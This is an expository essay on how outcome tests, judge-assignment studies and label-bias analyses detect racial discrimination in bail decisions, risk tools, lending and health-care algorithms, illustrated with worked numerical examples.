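The averages in the last row are higher for A than for B under either standard. Anyone relying on them would conclude that the judges favoured A. That conclusion is wrong in both cases, and in one of them the judges favoured B.

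When there are many judges, the analyst ranks them by leniency and combines the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. It requires that the choice of judge affects misconduct only through release, and that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would (monotonicity).

If monotonicity fails, the calculation can give a risk that no defendant has. Suppose the lenient judge detains 100 members of A at 10% risk whom the strict judge releases. The lenient judge then has 300 more releases and 150 more offences than the strict judge, which gives a rate of 50%, although nobody in the example has that risk.

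### Miami and Philadelphia

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied this test to 162,836 cases in Philadelphia and 93,417 in Miami-Dade between 2006 and 2014. Philadelphia's seven full-time bail judges rotated through shifts around the clock. In Miami, 170 trial judges took turns at weekend bail hearings. The researchers measured each judge's leniency separately for Black and white defendants, relative to other judges in the same court and period.

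Among defendants on the borderline between release and detention, the estimated rate of rearrest before the case ended was 23.6% for white defendants and 1.4% for Black defendants. The gap of 22.2 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.027), and a method that gave every judge equal weight produced a gap of 23.1 points. Judges were apparently willing to accept a much higher risk of rearrest for white defendants than for Black defendants.

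The averages would have suggested bias against white defendants instead, as in the last column of the table. Released Black defendants were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than released white defendants. Anwar and Fang's test, which compares decision makers of different races, detected no bias because Black and white judges treated defendants similarly.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inaccurate stereotypes. Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5%, and a judge who exaggerated this difference could overestimate the risk of Black defendants generally. In the researchers' model, the whole difference in release rates would arise if judges believed Black defendants' average risk was 28.8% when it was 23.5%.

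The other evidence for stereotypes is that the gap was large among inexperienced judges in Miami (48.7 points) but not statistically significant among experienced ones, or in Philadelphia. Experience should correct mistaken beliefs more readily than dislike. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because chance could account for the differences between the two cities and between experienced and inexperienced judges. Philadelphia also has only seven judges, too few for a precise comparison of neighbours, so the method could be wrong by as much as 16 points there, compared with less than 2 in Miami.

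The 1.4% figure is odd. If judges ranked defendants accurately and released everyone below a cut-off, the people at the edge would be the riskiest of those released. But Black defendants at the edge were safer than the average released Black defendant. Judges seem to have agreed on releasing some fairly risky Black defendants while disagreeing about much safer ones. This is good evidence that they misjudged risk, but also good reason to doubt that any judge had a cut-off near 1.4%.

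### New York and a broader definition of discrimination

For Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, the question was whether judges release Black and white defendants at the same rate when their actual outcomes would be the same. The outcome was whether a defendant, if released, would miss a hearing or be rearrested. Their measure is

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁

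where Δ₀ is the gap in release rates among people who would not commit such misconduct, Δ₁ is the gap among people who would, and μ is the share of all defendants who would. These are the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, so the measure is a weighted average of the two departures from error-rate parity.

The single-threshold rule releases 60% of B and 20% of A, a gap of 40 points. Among harmless people it releases 72% of B and 33% of A, and among the others 24% and 4%. The weighted average of these last two gaps, Δ, is 32 points, so by this measure 80% of the release gap would count as discrimination even though everyone faces the same threshold. Arnold and colleagues say their measure captures disparate impact, and they acknowledge that a judge can pass a marginal outcome test and still have such a gap.

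Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the calculation requires only each group's base rate. For example, the strict judge in the table released 180 members of A who did not offend. If A's base rate is 46%, 540 of its members would not offend if released, so that judge released a third of them. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among those defendants would equal the base rate. No judge does this, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

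The result depends somewhat on the shape assumed for the trend. In the running example, a straight line through the strict and lenient judges gives base rates of 50% for A and 23% for B, but the true rates are 46% and 25%. New York had 268 judges, some of them very lenient, so the trend there required much less extrapolation.

The New York sample contained 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases in the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

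| | Flexible trend | Straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released, white defendants | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Same, Black defendants | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| Release gap between people with the same outcome | 4.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of the 6.8-point gap | 62% | 79% |

The rest of the gap reflects the difference in misconduct rates. The finding that some disparity remains does not depend on the choice of trend. With the white misconduct rate at 34.6%, the Black misconduct rate would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to disappear. Closing the disparity would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

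Arnold and colleagues also estimated the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, using a model that lets judges differ in skill as well as leniency. The rate was 65.1% for white defendants and 57.6% for Black defendants. This 7.5-point gap is about a third as large as the gap in Miami and Philadelphia. Its standard error is 3.8 points, so it is only borderline evidence of a double standard.

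Judges' information about risk was also about 30% less precise for Black defendants. When the researchers simulated releasing more Black defendants until the rates at the edge were equal, Δ went from 4.7 points against Black defendants to 4.2 points against white defendants. This happened because imprecise information keeps a judge's estimates close to the group average. In New York that average was low enough for release, so judges released more of the Black defendants who would have committed misconduct and more of those who would not. Blurring the Broward County scores lowered the false positive rate for the same reason.

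The researchers also simulated release quotas that brought the disparate impact, Δ, close to zero, but a double standard remained, with a gap of 1.3 to 3.9 points at the margin of release. A court therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants before it asks economists to evaluate its judges.

### What a gap at the edge proves

In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue that even if an analyst knew the misconduct rates of defendants at the edge of release perfectly, those rates could be misleading if judges consider factors, other than race and risk, that the analyst cannot see.

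Suppose half the people at each level of risk, in both groups, are the sole carers of young children. Two judges think detaining carers does more harm, and both ignore group membership. The strict judge releases carers at 10% risk and nobody else. The lenient judge releases carers at up to 40% risk and other people at 10%.

| Additional people the lenient judge releases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
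| Carers at 40% risk | 200 | 150 |
| Others at 10% risk | 100 | 300 |
| Offences | 90 | 90 |
| Offence rate at the edge | 30% | 20% |

Two people with the same risk and the same family duties get the same decision regardless of group, and carers are equally common in both groups, but the test still indicates bias against B. The rates differ only because the groups have different numbers of people at each of the two cut-offs. Assuming monotonicity does not rule out this result, because monotonicity already holds here: the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge releases.

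Canay and colleagues show that the test can also miss real bias or identify the wrong group as the victim. The test is valid only if each judge compares expected misconduct with a cut-off that may depend on the defendant's race but not on anything else hidden from the analyst. It can therefore fail when a judge changes the cut-off out of concern for a defendant's children, job or health, or is prejudiced only against some Black defendants, such as those who speak or dress in a certain way.

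This condition can be partly checked, because if it holds, the misconduct rate among defendants at the edge should rise steadily from the strictest judge to the most lenient. Canay and colleagues point out in the first version of their paper that the Miami and Philadelphia estimates do not appear to rise this way. This is a serious problem for the 2018 study, and it fits the odd finding that Black defendants at the edge were safer than average.

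Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the marginal outcome test by defining bias differently. He calls a judge unbiased if the decisions could have come from applying a single cut-off to accurate predictions of misconduct based on race and any other information. A racial gap in misconduct rates among defendants at the cut-off rules this out, and the analyst does not need to know what information the judge had.

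If a judge predicts risk accurately and applies the same 40% cut-off to every group, then 40% of the people exactly at the cut-off in each group will commit misconduct. If these rates differ between groups, then the cut-offs differ, the predictions are wrong or the judge is pursuing some other aim.

By this definition, the two judges who spare carers are racially biased, which is a strange way to describe people who ignore race. Canay and colleagues have the stronger argument about what "biased" should mean. But Hull's result is still useful where the law limits what judges may consider. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing when setting bail, so a judge there who favored carers departed from the legal standard, even if the judge ignored race.

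Although their conclusions differ, both sides accept that the test detects a double standard when a judge predicts risk accurately and applies one cut-off within each race. They also agree that a gap between races does not by itself show whether the cause is dislike or mistaken beliefs, because a judge who requires Black defendants to be lower-risk before releasing them can make the same decisions as one who overestimates their risk by the same amount.

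Hull and his critics also agree that comparing different judges requires an assumption about how their rankings of defendants differ. New York judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates among the people they released, which is evidence against one such assumption, monotonicity. The 2022 study's estimates were similar with and without monotonicity, so violations of it may have little effect in practice. Gaebler and Goel consider the judge-assignment approach statistically compelling but note that it works only where assignment is nearly random and the records identify individual decision makers.

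### When judges override a risk tool

Risk tools such as the PSA have published cut-offs, which should make a double standard easier to find. But these tools only make recommendations, and the standard defendants face depends on when judges depart from them.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also changed their practice more after the law, which widened the racial gap across the state.

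Comparing override rates between groups is a kind of benchmark test and has the same weaknesses. Suppose a tool recommends release for everyone in the running example whose risk is below 50%, and reports only that their risk is "moderate". A judge who can tell a 10% risk from a 40% risk detains everyone at 35% or above. The judge applies the same threshold to both groups, but overrides the recommendation for 400 of the 600 moderate-risk people in A (67%) and 300 of the 900 in B (33%). Albright's comparison of similar defendants reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because judges see things that are not in the records.

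Outcomes are a better test of whether judges' overrides use real information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the assignment of cases to different judges to compare overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but prevent the best judges from using what they know.

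A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results for the tool. Judges saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seeing it did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have made them less accurate. The two studies are compatible, since they concern different courts, tools and decisions. Together they give a court good reason to test its own tool against its own judges before restricting overrides.

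Replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily reduce the disparity measured in New York either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied their method to a machine-learning tool for pretrial decisions there. The tool did not use race, but it recommended release about 8 points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have had the same outcome if released. The gap for the city's judges was 4.2 to 5.4 points. The tool's larger gap does not show that it applied a double standard, since the single-threshold rule in the running example has a gap of 32 points on the same measure.

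## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

Researchers who study bail decisions need to know what defendants did after release, but court records usually show only whether police arrested them again. All the criteria and tests described so far depend on records like these. Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes. Hit rates and error rates are calculated from those outcomes, and every version of the outcome test uses them, as do benchmark tests that adjust for risk, such as the one that Jung and colleagues applied to frisks. If the records are wrong, all these methods can be wrong together, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right.

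### A score that is calibrated to arrests

A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Label bias is error in the label that differs between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

Suppose that, unlike in the running example, groups A and B have identical risks of offending. Police record every offence in A but only half of those in B, and a developer's score accurately predicts recorded offences.

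| True risk of offending | People in each group | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 300 | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 40% |

Police will record an offence by 40% of the people in each group who score 40%, so the score passes the calibration check. But members of A with that score have a 40% chance of offending, while members of B with the same score have an 80% chance. The score makes A look twice as risky as B even though the groups are equally risky.

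A court that detains everyone who scores 35% or more detains 500 people in A and 200 in B. It releases the 300 members of B at 40% risk but detains the 300 members of A at the same risk. This is a double standard on true risk, even though the judge uses one cut-off score and may not realise anything is wrong. The table shows how the court's decisions look to an analyst who has the records and how they would look to someone who knew about every offence.

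| | Recorded offences, A / B | All offences, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 38% / 19% | 38% / 38% |
| Hit rate | 56% / 40% | 56% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 35.5% / 14.8% | 35.5% / 6.5% |
| False negative rate | 26.3% / 57.9% | 26.3% / 57.9% |

The outcome test gives the wrong answer here. It suggests bias against B, because B has the lower recorded hit rate, but the true hit rate is lower for A, and the bias is against A. The robust outcome test would also detect the bias against A with the true figures, but it is inconclusive with the recorded ones. A marginal outcome test finds no bias, because the least risky people detained have a recorded offence rate of 40% in both groups.

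The false positive rates correctly show that harmless members of A are more likely to be detained than harmless members of B, but they understate the gap because 80 of the 120 detained members of B with no recorded offence are offenders whom the police missed. If the court lowered A's false positive rate to 14.8% to match B's, harmless members of A would still be more than twice as likely to be detained as harmless members of B. The false negative rates happen to be right because the police miss the same share of offences at every level of risk in B.

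Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* that a real tool may appear fair when evaluators check it against re-arrests but still promote bias.

### Drug arrests and arrests for violence

How badly arrests misrepresent offending depends heavily on the crime, and the evidence of label bias is strongest for drugs. *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2013) reports that African Americans have been arrested for drug offenses at an average of about 4.5 times the rate of white Americans since 1990. In a 2009 national survey, 10.9% of African Americans and 8.9% of white Americans said they had used an illegal drug in the past month, a ratio of only 1.2.

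Mitchell and Caudy used data on individuals to test whether selling drugs, or using them in places where police patrol more, explained the disparity. Neither drug offending, other offending nor the type of neighbourhood accounted for it. The history of juvenile arrests also suggests that enforcement matters a great deal. In 1980 the drug arrest rate was slightly lower for Black juveniles than for white ones, and by 1990 it was six times as high. Yet Black high school seniors reported less drug use than white seniors in every year from 1975 to 2010. Lying in surveys could explain a change this large only if one group did a lot of it.

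Researchers therefore often prefer to predict arrests for violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, call such arrests the "most unbiased criterion available". They studied a risk tool for people under federal supervision and found that Black and white offenders with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates. They defend the use of arrests by noting that police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug use. They also cite surveys in which victims describe their attackers' race, and surveys in which people report their own offences. Both show roughly the same racial differences as the arrest figures.

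In 2003 D'Alessio and Stolzenberg found that police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault. If that is right, label bias in these crimes makes Black defendants look less risky, relative to white defendants, than they are.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this with police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. They too found higher arrest rates for white offenders in robberies (36%, compared with 19% for Black offenders) and assaults, and similar rates in murders and rapes. But the higher rates for white offenders came largely from differences between places. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But half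 of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with very few of those by white offenders.

The study covers only crimes that police knew about, with one victim and one offender. Its regression estimates of the effect of race changed with the sample of crimes, and sometimes changed sign. An earlier study that it cites found that when Black and white people committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. These findings don't justify assuming either that arrests for violence exaggerate Black defendants' risk or that they measure it accurately. A match between racial totals in arrest data and victim surveys doesn't show that arrests are accurate, because errors in different places can cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that scores may severely underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, because most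 reported rapes do not lead to an arrest.

Arrest records leave out people whom officers could have arrested but didn't. A newer paper, *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, uses differences in how readily officers make arrests to estimate the racial mix of everyone they could have arrested. In Chicago and Seattle, Black people were 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those whom officers could have arrested.

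### Feedback in predictive policing

Biased records do more damage when they determine where police look next. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The software sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes. In estimates based on a drug-use survey, drug use was spread much more widely across the city. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarize the argument, officers are more likely to record crime where they already patrol, so the predictions can entrench old patrol patterns.

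Suppose 100 drug offences take place every month in each of two districts, East and West, and each patrol records five offences in its district. With six patrols in the East and four in the West, police record 30 offences in the East and 20 in the West. If they assign the next month's patrols in proportion to these figures, they will again send six to the East and four to the West, and the imbalance will persist. If they send all ten to the district with more recorded crime, they will record 50 offences in the East and none in the West, and the model will appear to have been right.

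A simulation cannot show what police in Oakland would have done with the software. Drug crime also suits the argument unusually well, because police find most of it by looking for it. But victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, and those reports can help correct the records.

The same kind of loop can affect individuals. Stolzenberg et al. (2020) describe the theory that a criminal label leads to closer monitoring, which makes any later offence more likely to be detected.

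### Health spending as a measure of illness

The best-documented case of label bias is from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much a patient would cost. Because a high score helped patients get extra care, they were harmed when their scores understated their needs.

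The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But the score was badly miscalibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

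Cost was misleading because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the gap came from something else, such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors or discrimination by them.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients themselves, but this corrected only a small part of the problem.

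A count of diagnosed conditions may also be a biased label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. That would probably make the true gap larger than the count shows. Test results also showed a gap, with Black patients having worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients at the same score.

To correct this, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the label to an index of health and cost, keeping the same predictors and training method. In national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%. A court has no such easy remedy, because there is no more accurate record of crime for the developer to use.

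Wrong outcomes are less of a concern in lending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a missed payment is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. Lenders' main problem with outcome data is that many outcomes are missing.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders see repayment only for the loans they make, and courts see reoffending only by the defendants they release. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that it also arises in child protection, where some outcomes are recorded only for cases that officials decide to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in medical testing, hiring and financial auditing.

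In the running example, a lender using the single-threshold rule accepts 200 people in A and 600 in B, all at 10% risk. Its repayment data show a 10% default rate in both groups. An analyst who treated these borrowers as typical of all applicants would conclude that the groups were equally risky, although the base rates are 46% in A and 25% in B. A model trained on these borrowers alone would have no examples of people at 40% or 70% risk. The problem also affects audits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

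ProPublica partly avoided the problem in its COMPAS data by counting reoffending over two years in which the person was not in jail. This assumes that earlier detention did not change the person's behaviour, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider reasonable but not certain.

Lenders often use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from other cases. The usual version assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky. This assumption fails if the loan officer noticed something that is not in the file. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail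 even when the file is complete. In the running example, reweighting fails because the lender accepted nobody above 10% risk, so it has no accepted applicants comparable to those it rejected.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement between experts to fill in missing outcomes. If decision makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst records its outcome as bad. This makes sense if experts agree because they are right. But if every bank refuses everyone in the East, the method would record the 130 members of A there with a 10% risk as defaulters.

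### Lenient decision makers, bounds and random approvals

Differences between decision makers provide better evidence. In the judge-assignment studies of bail, for example, a lenient judge's records can fill in some of a strict judge's missing outcomes if both hear similar cases. But there is no direct evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

An analyst who doesn't want to guess how many refused applicants would have defaulted can calculate bounds on each group's base rate. In group A, the lender accepted 200 people, of whom 20 defaulted, and refused 800. If none of those 800 would have defaulted, A's base rate is 2%, and if all of them would have, it is 82%. For group B, the range is 6% to 46%. These bounds assume only that the recorded defaults are correct, but they are too wide to show which group is riskier.

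If a second lender had similar applicants but also accepted people at 40% risk, the ranges would narrow to 18–58% for A and 18–28% for B. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) cites earlier work that uses this kind of variation between decision-makers to bound how well a risk score predicts.

The most reliable fix is to approve some applicants at random. Suppose the lender gives loans to a random 5% of the 1,200 people it would otherwise refuse. It would make 60 loans, about 35 to people at 40% risk and 25 to people at 70%. With a gain of 35 on each repaid loan and a loss of 65 on each default, the expected cost is 1,050, or about 5% of the lender's profit. The lender gets unbiased though noisy estimates of the default rate among people it has been refusing. It needs to assume only that staff follow the random selection and that future applicants will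 resemble present ones.

Losing five per cent of profit is substantial but bearable for a lender, which could reduce the loss by excluding the riskiest applicants from random approval. If a court released people at random despite a 70% risk of violent crime, their victims would bear the harm. Random approvals also don't correct label bias. A court that released defendants at random but counted only arrests would have complete data on arrests, but not on the crimes defendants committed.

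### Errors in the predictors

Errors in the information that goes into a score are easier to correct than errors in the recorded outcome. Suppose two defendants, one from group A and one from group B, have both sold drugs four times and are equally likely to commit a violent crime. Police record half of such sales in group A and a quarter in group B, so the defendant from A has two drug arrests and the defendant from B has one. A model that ignores group membership rates the defendant from A as riskier.

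If the developer has accurate data on later violent crime, a model that includes group membership can learn that two drug arrests in A mean the same as one in B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call errors of this kind feature bias and recommend either including group membership or fitting a separate model for each group. The correction fails if the developer predicts drug arrests instead. Police will also be twice as likely to record a future drug sale in A, so the model will correctly predict that the member of A is more likely to be arrested again, and the higher score will remain.

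In Skeem and Lowenkamp's data, criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference between Black and white offenders' average risk scores. Some of that difference reflects behaviour and some reflects decisions by police and prosecutors, and researchers dispute the proportions. A developer who uses race to correct for those decisions may violate the law on disparate treatment.

### When an extra predictor makes a score worse

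Adding a predictor generally improves a model or leaves it unchanged when the recorded outcomes are accurate and there is enough data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a predictor can make a model worse when the recorded outcomes are biased.

In a hypothetical group of people with one past arrest each, half live in a heavily policed area and half in a lightly policed one. Police record half of all offences in the first area and a quarter in the second, so one arrest stands for about two offences in the first and four in the second. As a result, in this example, 30% of the people in the first area will offend again, compared with 40% in the second.

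| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend again | 30% | 40% |
| Police will record it | 15% | 10% |
| Score with area included | 15% | 10% |
| Score without area | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The model that includes the area predicts arrests better, but it ranks the two kinds of people in the wrong order of risk. Leaving out the area lowers the average squared distance between the score and the true risk of offending from 0.056 to 0.053. Both models give scores that are far too low, but without the area, people no longer get higher scores for living where police patrol most.

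The general theorem concerns a true outcome Y, a recorded outcome Y′, the predictors X already in the model and an additional predictor Z. Write Ŷ(X, Z) for the best prediction of Y′ from all the predictors. If

Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X) ≤ 0

then leaving out Z gives a mean squared error for Y that is no higher, and usually lower. In words, if people who are alike on X get higher predictions when their true risk is lower, the extra predictor does harm. When the prediction is linear in Z, it is enough that Z is related to Y and Y′ in opposite directions among people with the same X. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

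A developer can check how Z relates to arrests but usually not how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, but they had to simulate the true offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the score if they assumed that, among people with the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Leaving it out made the score worse if they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A court therefore cannot use this exercise to decide which model to use.

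Their second test is more convincing because it includes a measure of the true outcome. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, they trained two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. The smaller model identified more patients with high medical needs at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

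The theorem complicates the case against the redlining bank, which was at fault for ignoring incomes and credit histories. But a lender can't use it to justify ignoring income. The lender's label is default, so for the theorem to apply, income would have to predict recorded defaults in one direction and actual defaults in the other. Whether a developer should leave an input out of a model depends on how the records were produced, and can't be determined from the model's accuracy statistics.

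### Accurate scores and unjust base rates

Suppose the records are sound and group A's true base rate is 46% because of past injustice, such as segregated schools and exclusion from jobs. Some people think this history makes even a perfectly accurate score unfair.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues disagree. They accept that past social and economic discrimination produced differences in reoffending, but argue that this does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate. Similarly, a doctor would not understate the risk of lung disease for patients whose landlords had exposed them to pollution. The researchers consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying a real pattern. They think governments should try to reduce the differences in reoffending, which altering the scores would not do.

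The opposing view focuses on what institutions do with the score. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that using risk assessment in sentencing might worsen unjust disparities, and objected to basing sentences on factors a person cannot control. Skeem and Lowenkamp deny that a difference in average scores proves a test biased, but they acknowledge that using even a perfect measure of risk could be seen as unfair. They quote the legal scholar Richard Frase's concern that such disparities undermine the legitimacy of the law and make people less willing to obey it. On this view, a state that helped to make members of A riskier wrongs them again when it detains them for being risky.

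The doctor's case is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems, because the patients get treatment. If a court used the same scores to offer housing or drug treatment, group A's higher scores would get its members more help, and few people would object to the scores being accurate. The objection is therefore better directed at detention than at the score. Lowering everyone's score in A by ten points would release the 400 people at 40% risk, of whom 160 would offend, and would also keep officials from seeing who needs help most.

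The court still has reason to treat the injustice as relevant. It might spend more on alternatives to detention, or require stronger grounds for detaining anyone. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite professional standards that favour the test with smaller group differences when two are equally valid and cost about the same. Whether the court should also accept more risk from members of A depends on what the state owes them and how much of the burden of meeting that obligation should fall on their potential victims, many of whom are also in A.
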